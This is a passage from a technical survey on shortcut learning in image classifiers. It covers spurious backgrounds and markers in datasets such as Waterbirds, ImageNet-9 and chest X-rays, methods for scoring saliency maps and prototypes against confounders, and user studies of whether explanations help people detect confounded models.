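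### Birds on borrowed backgrounds

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of CUB photographs and pasted onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. About 95% of the training birds have a matching background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, count 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among these four groups.

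Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, fine-tuned five pretrained networks on Waterbirds. Average accuracy was 83–89%, but worst-group accuracy was only 46–70%. A low worst-group accuracy does not prove reliance on the background, because the birds in that group may be hard to recognise anywhere. Le and colleagues therefore varied the share of training birds on mismatched backgrounds and tested a small network, ResNet-18, on the same birds over both land and water:

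| Training birds on a mismatched background | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

In the first row, the background carries no information about the label, and the network is equally accurate on land and water, although it is less accurate on waterbirds than on landbirds. In the standard version, where 5% of the training pictures have mismatched backgrounds, moving a waterbird from water to land halves the accuracy. Since the birds are the same, the background must cause the drop. Even when trained with no mismatched pictures, the network recognises some birds on the wrong background, so it has learned something about the birds themselves.

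Roder and Schweighofer's ordinary ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 75%, which fell to 33% when they left out the 240 mismatched training pictures. Without those pictures, they reached about 92% by automatically cutting out the training birds and pasting them onto random backgrounds. They also tried large general models that had no training on Waterbirds. Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, reached 71% when instructed to ignore the background. CLIP, an older model that matches images to captions, reached 32%. But CLIP's accuracy over all the pictures was only 60%, so the category "waterbird" may have caused errors as well as the backgrounds.

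TravelingBirds, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses all 200 CUB species. Each species has its own type of background scene in the training set, and the scenes are reassigned in the test set, so a model that relies on the background loses test accuracy. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, fine-tuned a pretrained ConvNeXt-tiny on this dataset, and it scored 59.5%. The same architecture reaches roughly 86% on unaltered CUB photographs.

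### Photographs from ImageNet

The ImageNet-9 backgrounds challenge recombines objects and backgrounds from existing photographs. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle, with 450 test pictures each. In the Mixed-Same version of the test set, each object has a background from another picture of its own class, while in Mixed-Rand the background comes from a random class. The score, the BG-Gap, is the difference in accuracy between these two versions.

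A ResNet-50 trained on the whole of ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6 points. It scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 20 points above Mixed-Rand, but 14 of those points come from the cutting and pasting or the loss of the original scene, rather than from a background of the wrong class. Comparisons within Waterbirds avoid this problem because all its pictures are composites.

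A ResNet-50 trained only on photographs of the nine broad classes had a gap of 14 points. Xiao and colleagues checked whether ImageNet's finer classes or its larger number of pictures explained the difference and found no evidence for either. Networks they trained on backgrounds alone reached 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network choose the background's class, though this is a worst case, since they searched through many backgrounds for each object.

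*Salient ImageNet* (2021) looked for confounders inside a trained network. It took the five features that mattered most to the network for each class and showed crowd workers pictures and heatmaps of where each feature responded. The workers judged whether each feature responded to the main object, to separate objects or to the background, and classed 160 of 1,160 features as spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features among 5,000. Of these classes, 357 had at least one spurious feature, and in 15 all five were spurious. The resulting masks let researchers add noise to the core or the spurious region of a picture and compare the loss of accuracy.

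These judgements depend on the heatmaps, so errors in the heatmaps can make them wrong. When the researchers checked whether each feature highlighted the same thing in many more pictures, 96% of the core features passed but only 87% of the spurious ones did, so the masks are less dependable for spurious features. The 2021 paper also acknowledges that the method may miss cues without a location, such as a person's sex.

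Hard ImageNet contains 15 classes in which networks depend heavily on context. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) describes its test versions, which remove the object's colour and texture, or its shape as well, and leave the surroundings. A network with high accuracy on these pictures must be using the surroundings. The paper reports that a network pretrained without labels had a large drop in accuracy when the object was removed. A modified form of pretraining made the drop larger, which the paper interprets as less reliance on context.

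### Objects recognised by their companions

A confounder can also be another object, such as the player behind a ball. Cropping out the scenery may leave the player in the picture, and an explanation that highlights a person looks less like an error than one that highlights an empty court. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on ImageNet with a method called token discarding.

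In a vision transformer, the vector for each patch of the picture is called a token. The networks in this study use 196 tokens and, unlike convolutional networks, can process a picture with one of them missing. Kang and colleagues removed each token in turn and recorded its influence,

$$\delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the network's confidence in the correct class and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ is its confidence without token $k$. They then compared the most influential token outside the object's bounding box with the most influential one inside:

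$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \,\in\, \text{outside}} \delta_k}{\max_{k \,\in\, \text{inside}} \delta_k}$$

A value above 1 means that the single most important patch lies outside the object. A companion measure, A-TSI, compares averages instead of maxima.

They applied this to three networks with the same architecture. One was trained on labels, and the other two, DINO and MAE, began with pretraining that used no labels. From ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, they excluded 11,221 in which the object's box filled almost the whole frame. On the 26,317 remaining pictures that all three networks classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the network trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The training method thus affects where in a picture a network's evidence comes from, even when its answers are right.

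The values were much higher for some sports classes. For ping-pong balls they were between 3.2 and 4.8, depending on the network, and for ice-hockey pucks between 3.1 and 3.8. Basketballs, volleyballs and rugby balls also ranked near the top. Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred pictures with high values and report that in sports classes the networks tended to focus on the person rather than the ball. Some other high values came from watermarks. The class "space bar" scored up to 5.0, but its pictures are nearly identical to those of "typewriter keyboard", so the high value is due more to overlapping labels than to a confounder.

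The measure exaggerates the problem for small objects. A ping-pong ball may occupy a single patch, which leaves 195 outside it, and the largest of 195 random numbers usually exceeds a single other one. Object size also affects the finding that misclassified pictures have higher values. For the network trained on labels, the average M-TSI was 0.94 on pictures that at least one network got wrong and 0.64 on pictures that every network got right. But the difference reversed for objects covering more than 80 patches, and misclassified pictures did not have higher A-TSI values.

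Removing one token at a time can also miss a confounder. If a lake fills 100 patches, removing one leaves 99 that still show water, so the network's confidence barely changes and every patch of the lake appears unimportant. The method is better suited to small cues such as a watermark or a face.

*Corner Cases* (2025) erased the main object from ImageNet pictures and filled the gap with plausible surroundings. Networks still recognised several classes with high accuracy, including snorkel, bobsled, canoe, volleyball, basketball and geyser. The last three were also among the highest-scoring classes in Kang and colleagues' study, so their scores there are unlikely to be due to size alone.

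Erasing the ball leaves both the players and the court in the picture, so it does not show which of them the network used. To find out, researchers need pictures in which the background and the co-occurring objects vary separately. UrbanCars, a collection of composite pictures of vehicles, was designed for this purpose. Its two confounders are the background and a co-occurring object, and researchers can replace either while keeping the other.

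Part-based networks have the same problem. In *Mitigating the Effect of Incidental Correlations on Part-based Learning*, Bhatt, Das and colleagues (2023) show a vision transformer with learned parts whose maps fall on the surroundings of a laptop and miss the laptop. They suggest that a network trained mostly on devices lying on tables may learn to attend to the table. This is one example, so it does not show how often this happens.

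### Scoring explanations against object masks

If someone has outlined the object in each picture, a program can check whether a saliency map falls on it. The most common score is the energy pointing game (EPG), the share of the map's total credit that lies inside the outline:

$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{object}} a_i}{\sum_{i} a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the credit that pixel $i$ receives, with negative values set to zero. A map that spread its credit evenly would score the fraction of the picture that the object fills, so scores are not comparable between collections whose objects differ in size. Alshami and colleagues' ordinary network scored 91% on a 100-class selection from ImageNet, where it classified 89% of the pictures correctly, and 37% on Hard ImageNet, where it classified 96% correctly.

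They also tested AIM, their own training method, which makes a network discard part of its feature maps. The table compares their ordinary network with two versions of AIM that differ in how much of the feature maps they keep and how many layers they use. Each cell gives accuracy, then the EPG score. For Waterbirds, accuracy means worst-group accuracy, and the percentage is the share of training birds on matching backgrounds.

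| Network | Waterbirds, 100% | Waterbirds, 95% | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.6 / 57.2 | 81.6 / 68.3 | 59.5 / 74.4 |
| AIM, keeping 35% | 77.1 / 57.2 | 90.7 / 63.0 | 71.5 / 72.6 |
| AIM, keeping 25% | 74.0 / 58.0 | 92.7 / 75.0 | 77.4 / 85.0 |

Alshami and colleagues emphasise that accuracy and EPG rose together, as they did in the last row. But the version that keeps 35% nearly doubled worst-group accuracy in the first column with no change in EPG, and in the other two columns its accuracy rose while its EPG fell. The score clearly failed to reveal a problem with the ordinary network on TravelingBirds. Almost three-quarters of the credit lay on the bird, but the network was far less accurate than on ordinary photographs because the scenes had changed.

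This can happen when evidence on the object cancels out. Suppose that some parts of a bird add 3 to the score for "waterbird", others subtract 3, and the water adds 1. The total is 1, so the network predicts "waterbird". A map that shows only positive credit gives the bird 3 and the water 1, for an EPG of 75%. If the bird stands on land instead and the background subtracts 1, the total is -1 and the prediction changes. The label therefore depends on the background, even though the map gives the water only a quarter of the credit.

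Information can also move within the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, trace this by running a network on a picture and on a matched copy without a certain cue, such as the background. At each layer $l$, they take the values at the cue's original position from the copy and insert them into the run on the full picture. If $z$ is the score for the predicted class and $z_l$ is the score after the replacement, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes is

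$$W_l = \frac{z(\text{picture}) - z_l}{z(\text{picture}) - z(\text{copy})}$$

The replacement reverses most of the effect in early layers but often little of it in later layers, because information about the cue has spread to other positions. Grad-CAM uses a late layer, so it could attribute information from the water to the bird's position, although Wang and Lu did not test saliency maps.

Le and colleagues' work on skin photographs supports the same conclusion. In their version of the ISIC collection, coloured patches appear in nearly half the pictures of benign lesions and in none of the malignant ones. A ResNet-18 recognised 57% of malignant lesions in test pictures without a patch, but only 37% when the researchers inserted one. They then used Grad-CAM to map what each unit in the network's last layer responded to, and switched off the units whose maps lay more than 70% on the patch.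 Recognition rose to 59% without a patch and 40% with one, so the patch still lowered recognition by 19 percentage points, compared with 20 before. The maps had identified units that respond to the patch, but most of the patch's influence went through other units.

A low EPG is also ambiguous, because the background may be a suppressor or may contain conspicuous edges like those of the watermarks in Clark and colleagues' experiment.

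### Searching for an unknown confounder

An object mask shows how much credit falls outside the object but not which features receive it, and a large collection has too many maps for a person to check each one. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019 in their study of the horse photographs, reduces this work by grouping similar maps. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a map for every picture of a class, then shrinks the maps to a common size. It links each map to the ones most similar to it and divides the linked maps into clusters for a person to inspect.

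For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy separated the horse pictures into four clusters. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one cluster, the photographer's tag in two (one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures), and hurdles and other riding-related objects in the fourth. SpRAy therefore found co-occurring objects as well as the tag. But a cluster shows only that many maps look alike, so a person still has to decide whether the common pattern is a confounder. A shortcut whose position varies from picture to picture may not form a cluster.

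*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for cases where the auditor suspects a confounder but cannot see it. The main example is a patient's sex, which a network can detect in a chest X-ray although people find it hard to point to the evidence. OSCAR compares three networks. The audited network predicts the diagnosis, a reference network predicts the same diagnosis after training on balanced data, and an attribute network predicts sex.

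The method divides every saliency map into regions and ranks the regions by their average credit. It takes each region's median rank over all the test images, which gives one list of ranks per network. By linear regression, it removes from the audited and attribute networks' lists whatever the reference network's list can predict. If $u_r$ and $v_r$ are the standardised remainders for region $r$, and there are $n$ regions, the result is a partial correlation:

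$$\rho = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n} u_r v_r$$

A high value means that the audited network differs from the reference network in the same regions as the network that predicts sex does. Each product $u_r v_r$ is one region's contribution to the value, and together the products map the suspected shortcut.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. With ResNet-50 networks, the correlations were about 0.96, 0.91 and 0.89. These values are less impressive than they look, because only 50 of 10,000 images in the face and X-ray training sets broke the link between label and sex, so the audited network had almost the same task as the attribute network. The researchers also ran a better test, raising the share of exceptions from 10% to 40%. Worst-group accuracy improved, and the correlation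 fell to near zero for X-rays and below zero for faces, as it should if it measures reliance on sex.

They also found that a network can contain information about sex without relying on it. A simple classifier could predict a person's sex from the internal features of the biased face network with an AUROC of 0.98. It did nearly as well, at 0.97, with the balanced network, whose worst-group accuracy was much higher.

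Achara and colleagues checked the maps by weakening the features in the suspect regions and strengthening those in regions associated with the task. On faces, this raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%, while shuffled maps left it at 21% on average. On X-rays, it rose only from 26% to 30%, and with another architecture it fell slightly. They think the cue is spread over much of the X-ray rather than contained in a small region.

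OSCAR needs a named attribute, labels for it, and aligned images, so it suits faces and scans better than photographs of birds. Its test also overstates significance because it shuffles regions as if they were independent, although neighbouring regions in an upsampled Grad-CAM map have similar values.

Because OSCAR averages over all the images, it can overlook a shortcut that affects only some of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, from August 2026, analyses each image separately. It maps the regions that support agreement with the attribute network and those that support agreement with the reference network, joins the two maps, and sorts the results into eight recurring patterns. An image can show several patterns at once. The five test collections were faces, chest X-rays, Waterbirds, tissue samples from different hospitals, and skin photographs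 from two sources, all with a strong correlation introduced into the training data.

The patterns helped find errors. Of the ten most typical pictures in one group of faces, nine were of men, eight showed blond hair, and the network misclassified nine. The researchers also estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk of error. In every collection, the 20% of images ranked riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors.

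Masking gave more mixed results. The researchers covered an eighth of each picture and measured accuracy and the gap between the best and worst groups. For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, covering the regions that the group maps associated with the task lowered accuracy by 26.5 points, while covering random regions lowered it by 8.7. Covering the supposed shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but it widened the gap between groups by 1.7 points instead of narrowing it as expected. Perhaps covering an eighth of the picture is too little, since plenty of water remains visible. On chest X-rays the gap narrowed by 6 to 12 points, depending on which maps were used to place the mask. On the tissue samples it widened by up to 10 points, probably because differences in staining affect the whole image.

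Changing features inside the network worked better. For a vision transformer on Waterbirds, suppressing shortcut regions and amplifying task regions narrowed a 42-point gap by about 10 points and raised accuracy by 3.7. A bright area on the maps may still be one that neither network uses much, because a region also counts towards the shortcut if both networks rank it lower than the reference network would predict. The paper warns against reading the maps as causal evidence.

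### Markers on chest X-rays

Chest X-rays became the standard medical example partly because of a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospital systems. The networks could identify where an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was much more common at one hospital system than at another, so an image's origin helped predict the diagnosis. The networks were often less accurate on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data.

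In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays. The positive and negative X-rays came from different collections, as in Bontempelli and colleagues' later experiment. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but also laterality markers (letters that show which side of the patient is which) and text near the edges of the images. Technicians at different hospitals use different markers, so a marker can reveal an X-ray's source and therefore the likely diagnosis.

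A highlighted marker is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The map may highlight the letter only because it is conspicuous, like the planted watermarks, or because it acts as a suppressor. A map that highlights only the lungs doesn't rule out use of the marker, just as a high EPG score doesn't rule out use of the background. More maps of the same kind wouldn't resolve this, because they are all computed on images with unaltered markers. DeGrave et al. therefore swapped markers between X-rays and found that the network's output changed. This shows that the marker influences the network, though swapping a suppressor could also change the output.

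Editing an image to test a model can give misleading results. In one of Kang and colleagues' checks, a ResNet-50 labelled a partly masked panda "soccer ball", while a vision transformer that skipped the masked patches still recognised the animal. The ResNet-50's answer changed because of how the mask looked, and not just because of what it hid. Someone who erases a marker from an X-ray should therefore erase a similar area elsewhere for comparison, much as Xiao and colleagues compared two kinds of composite. Swapping one hospital's marker for another's is better, because the edited image still looks like an X-ray.

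Researchers cannot make such an edit when a cue fills the whole image, as a scanner's contrast or the traces of a patient's sex do, but they can change the training data instead. When Achara and colleagues added X-rays that broke the link between sex and diagnosis, the worst-group accuracy rose. This is good evidence that the correlation had caused many of the errors, but it does not show which pixels carried the correlation.

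## What people conclude from explanations of confounded models

An explanation misleads only if someone draws a wrong conclusion from it, and measuring saliency maps and prototypes cannot show whether anyone does. Researchers have therefore shown explanations to people and asked them to judge a model, a prediction or a prototype. Participants did best when researchers told them what kind of evidence to object to and showed that evidence separately from the rest of the image.

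### Whether to deploy a confounded model

After measuring saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues had 200 people rate networks that identify dog breeds. Some of the networks relied on a planted signal. Participants said how likely they were to recommend a network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals.

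The study compared three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for predefined concepts, and a ranking of training pictures by their influence on the prediction. In a control condition, participants saw only the network's predictions. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

The table gives the median ratings. Adebayo and colleagues compared each explanation with the control, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Because the tests compared means, two conditions can differ significantly and still have the same median.

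| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Confounded network, not warned | Confounded network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training-picture ranking | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the warned participants who used TCAV gave the confounded network a median rating below the neutral 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is the only one of the methods that is effective, and only when the signal is visible and people know about it.

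The first of these conclusions is a little too harsh. Unwarned participants in the control condition rated both networks 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they still rated the normal network 4 but lowered the confounded one to 3, so the explanations made them hesitate but not reject it. The ranking of training pictures lowered both ratings to 3, which suggests it made people more doubtful without helping them tell the networks apart.

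The second conclusion may be too favorable to TCAV. TCAV users rated the two networks one point apart with or without a warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, so it seems to have made users stricter but no better at telling the networks apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. But a warning clearly has a drawback, because it also lowered the control group's rating of the normal network from 4 to 3, while their rating of the confounded network stayed at 4.

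TCAV probably had an advantage because it scores named concepts, so a person who has heard about the hospital tag can look up its score. With a SmoothGrad map, the same person has to find the tag in a noisy image and decide whether the highlighting is strong enough to matter.

Adebayo and colleagues review two earlier studies whose results were also discouraging. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of a classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new images. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found saliency maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

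In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people learned to predict a classifier's decisions from examples. One group saw an explanation with each example, another saw none, and a third saw a map of whatever was visually conspicuous in the picture, computed without the classifier. The third group predicted the decisions less well than the group with no explanation. If saliency maps mostly follow what is conspicuous, as Clark and colleagues concluded, people who see them may be no better off than the third group.

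### Trust in explanations of wrong predictions

Prototype networks are supposed to be easier to understand than saliency maps. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared the saliency method Grad-CAM, the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and BagNet, a network that scores small regions of a picture separately and adds up the scores. The comparison consisted of 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited online, who typically knew little about machine learning.

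In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was right, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the class names to stop people from relying on what they already knew. The table shows the results for bird photographs. The last column covers only pictures that the network classified correctly.

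| Method | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Chose the right class out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet's explanations helped most in the first task, where people believed correct predictions 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The difference was 5 points with Grad-CAM and only 3 with ProtoTree. Participants using Grad-CAM did best in the second task, but they found the right class only 26% of the time when the network's prediction was wrong.

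Kim and colleagues attribute the trust in wrong predictions to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust. The first task cannot establish that the explanations caused this trust, because it had no comparison group without them. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the class names were hidden. Participants may have been inclined to trust a computer anyway. The results show that the explanations often failed to correct trust in wrong predictions.

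BagNet's results also show that a faithful explanation can be hard to read. BagNet predicts the class whose map has the highest total, so participants could identify its prediction by picking the reddest of four maps. They identified it for only 50% of the correct predictions and 30% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues suspect that the maps for the highest-scoring classes look too similar to tell apart.

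Participants' confidence had almost no correlation with how well a Grad-CAM map covered the bird, as measured by the energy pointing game and two other metrics. A high score on these metrics is therefore a poor predictor of whether people will believe the explanation.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's similarity scores. For ProtoPNet, the evidence of a mismatch is weaker than the paper suggests. Agreement here would produce a negative correlation, presumably because the best match has the lowest rank. The two studies found correlations of −0.25 and −0.52. Neither was significant, but the reported p-values imply that each was calculated from about ten data points. A sample that small could fail to detect moderate agreement between people and ProtoPNet about similarity.

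*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the study's treatment of prototype networks for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, sorting the prototypes by class and hiding the activation values that the network uses. The objection about activations is fair, since a user who knew that a match was weak might well have discounted it. But Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because pilot participants found them overwhelming. Few laypeople could have used the complete explanation from the study's ProtoTree, which has 511 decision nodes, so participants had to judge only the last two on the path.

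Even so, participants valued having explanations. Before giving them up, they wanted an average of 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more for high-risk uses such as driving. This preference could be harmful if a confounded model's explanations reassure users without helping them notice the model's errors.

None of these networks had a planted confounder, and telling right predictions from wrong ones is a different skill from finding a shortcut. Someone who judged every prediction perfectly could still approve a network that recognises ducks from the water around them, since most of its answers would be right.

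### Marking confounded prototypes

In a third kind of study, people look directly for the confounder. Bontempelli and colleagues used such judgements in ProtoPDebug, their method of correcting a ProtoPNet. They recruited laypeople online and showed them bird photographs on which a coloured overlay marked the patch that had activated a prototype. The participants judged whether the overlay covered some part of the bird or only or almost only background. Ten new people did this in each of three rounds, and between rounds the researchers retrained the network to avoid the patches that people had judged to be background.

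People took about six seconds per picture and agreed with one another 96% of the time. At least eight out of ten people judged 19 of 97 patches to be background in the first round, 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third. Only 12 patches in all had fewer than eight people in agreement.

The 96% measures how often participants agreed, not how often they were right. Bontempelli and colleagues had outlines of the birds and could have checked the answers against them, but they report only agreement. They also paid a bonus for agreeing with the other participants, which rewards the obvious answer, and removed very small patches that would have been hard to see. Still, the task is so easy that most of the answers were probably right.

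The participants' task was easy because the researchers had already decided that background was the wrong evidence, cut the network's evidence into patches, and reduced each judgement to a choice between two answers. The researchers did not have to name the specific confounder, though. Participants marked branches and sky in the first round, and when the retrained network relied on the sea instead, they identified that too by answering the same question.

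The question also limits what people can find. A patch of sea that includes the edge of a wing counts as part of the bird, so the participants would have been right to accept it even if the network was responding to the sea. They also could not tell whether the overlay was in the right place, and ten people can agree perfectly about what a patch shows even when the network was using something else.

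*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can find planted squares among a much larger number of prototypes. The researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 CUB species, with a different colour for each species. They trained several ProtoPNets and chose one that did much better on the training pictures than on pictures without squares. They judged 27 of its 1,509 prototypes to be clearly confounded. They then asked people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a coloured patch, and offered $10 extra for finding them all within 30 minutes.

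Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers rejected 20, either for finding at most two of the 27 confounded prototypes or for removing more than two that came from photographs without a square. Only four people earned the bonus, though some of the others may have found all 27 too slowly, since the 31 accepted participants took 33.6 minutes on average. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that laypeople can remove the confounding quickly, but their conclusion covers only the people who passed the screening. Two in five failed it, even though the researchers had told them exactly what to look for and a coloured square is about as obvious as a confounder can be.

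The 31 participants removed an average of 81 prototypes, three times the number the researchers had listed. Many of the additional ones may have shown part of a square, since the screening allowed very few removals from photographs without squares. The researchers' list was also conservative, since seven prototypes whose boxes lay mostly on a square remained after one participant had found all 27 on it. So even with squares, it's not always clear which prototypes are confounded, and it would be much less clear with water or foliage.

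### Recognising a cue and discovering one

These studies differ mainly in how much the researchers left participants to work out. To reject a confounded network without a warning, Adebayo and colleagues' participants had to notice the cue, realise that it was not a legitimate reason for the prediction, and decide that the problem was serious enough to reject the network. Bontempelli and colleagues' participants only had to recognise a patch of background, because the researchers had decided in advance how to turn their answers into a judgement about the network.

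People can fail even when they know what to look for. The warning did not lead SmoothGrad users to reject the confounded network, and many of Donnelly and colleagues' participants overlooked squares they had been told about. The display also has to isolate the cue, as a TCAV score or a cropped patch does, and there must be few enough items to examine properly. A person who looked at all 1,509 prototypes in 33.6 minutes would have had about 1.3 seconds for each, compared with the six seconds people took in Bontempelli and colleagues' study.

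This gives prototype networks a practical advantage over saliency maps, provided that the confounder fits into a patch and the box is accurate. A developer who does not know the confounder can check whether each prototype shows part of the bird, but has no equally simple check for a saliency map that covers both the bird and the water. The advantage is smaller for confounders that lie on the object itself or affect the whole picture, such as compression.

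The studies also differed in their pictures, networks and tasks, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Only Adebayo and colleagues varied the warning while keeping the explanation the same. A direct test would show two groups the same prototypes, then ask one group whether each patch is background and the other whether the network is fit for use.

### What the laboratory tasks leave out

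Most of the participants were laypeople, and their tasks needed little expertise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is far from real use and that a better study would involve experts such as ornithologists. It is hard to predict whether experts would do better. An ornithologist who knows where a species lives might accept a patch of sea that a layperson would reject. Enouen and Galhotra note that an expert may even want to keep a concept that is spurious in this sense, if it is likely to keep working in practice. The X-ray part of Bontempelli and colleagues' work does not show how experts would judge explanations, because the researchers marked the prototypes themselves and objected only to obvious errors, such as areas outside the body.

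Laboratory participants also have unusually good reason to be suspicious. In Donnelly and colleagues' study, they knew the network was defective, and the researchers paid them to find the defects. A developer checking a series of mostly sound networks has less reason to keep looking and loses time on every false alarm. None of the studies compared explanations from frozen and fine-tuned backbones, so they give no direct evidence on whether fine-tuning changes what people conclude.

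The tasks are harder than real audits in one respect, because participants could look at an explanation but could not test what it suggested. A developer who notices a highlighted tag can erase it and see whether the prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse photographs. An explanation that only raises a doubt may be useful to such a developer, and the unwarned participants who lowered their rating from 4 to 3 had at least begun to doubt.

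## Frozen against fine-tuned features on confounded bird images

The claim that fine-tuning on confounded data makes explanations more misleading rests mainly on one study, *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms* (Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, 2023). *Neurocomputing* published a peer-reviewed version, *IDEAL* (2025), named after the study's method. The study used prototypes to classify the birds of confounded CUB, first with frozen features and then with features fine-tuned on the confounded pictures. In most comparisons, fine-tuning made the predictions more vulnerable to the squares planted as confounders. The study measured only predictions, so it does not establish that fine-tuning made the explanations worse.

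The bird results are the same in both versions, but the conclusions differ. The preprint concludes that fine-tuning modern networks such as vision transformers on confounded data leads to "both inferior performance and interpretations". The journal version's conclusion mentions only inferior performance, although the article still states earlier that fine-tuning leads to confounded interpretations.

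### Classifying a picture by its nearest prototype

In *IDEAL*, Angelov, Kangin and Zhang separate two steps that ProtoPNet combines. First, a backbone $\phi$ turns every training picture into a list of features, which has 768 numbers for their vision transformer. Then k-means clustering chooses the prototypes of each class. It starts with a few provisional centres, assigns each picture to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its pictures, and repeats this until the centres settle. A new picture $x$ gets the class of the nearest prototype:

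$$\hat{y} = \text{class of } \arg\min_{p \in P} \lVert \phi(x) - p \rVert$$

Here $P$ is the set of all prototypes, each a list of features. (The published formulas define $d$ as the negative distance and then minimise it, which would select the farthest prototype. The examples make clear that the nearest one wins.)

A k-means centre is an average, so it usually doesn't correspond to any picture, although a user can look at the pictures in its cluster. The second variant replaces each centre with the real training picture closest to it. Only this variant gives the user a picture that the network compared with the new one, but it is somewhat less accurate on ordinary data.

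When the backbone is frozen, the method trains no weights. It uses the labels only to sort the training pictures into classes before clustering, so the labels cannot increase the influence of a feature that responds to a coloured square. The fine-tuned version first trains the backbone on the labelled target pictures, then applies the same clustering and nearest-prototype rule.

This makes the comparison cleaner than one between two ProtoPNets. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, note that when the backbone and prototypes train together, nobody can separate the quality of the prototypes from the effect of adapting the backbone. For this reason, they adopted IDEAL's frozen setting for endoscopy images, though they did not test for confounders.

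### From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

Before the bird experiment, Angelov and colleagues tested how well fine-tuned features transfer to another task. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then used its features to classify CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with 100 classes. The table compares the CIFAR-100 accuracy of the fine-tuned features and the original frozen features. xDNN is an earlier method that picks prototypes by how densely the training pictures lie around them.

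| Choice of prototypes | Frozen features | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.4% | 63.9% |
| xDNN | 76.2% | 64.6% |
| k-means | 79.1% | 73.5% |

The paper's term for this, overfitting, is misleading because the network had learned its own task well. Fine-tuning raised the k-means version's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.6% to 98.5%, but the network had apparently lost some distinctions that the ten labels did not require. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 instead raised accuracy on that dataset to 90.5%, well above the accuracy with frozen features.

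The same kind of loss could occur on confounded bird images. If a coloured square already separates two species of albatross, the network can tell them apart in training without preserving the differences in their plumage. But the CIFAR experiment has no planted confounder, so it supports this only as a possible mechanism.

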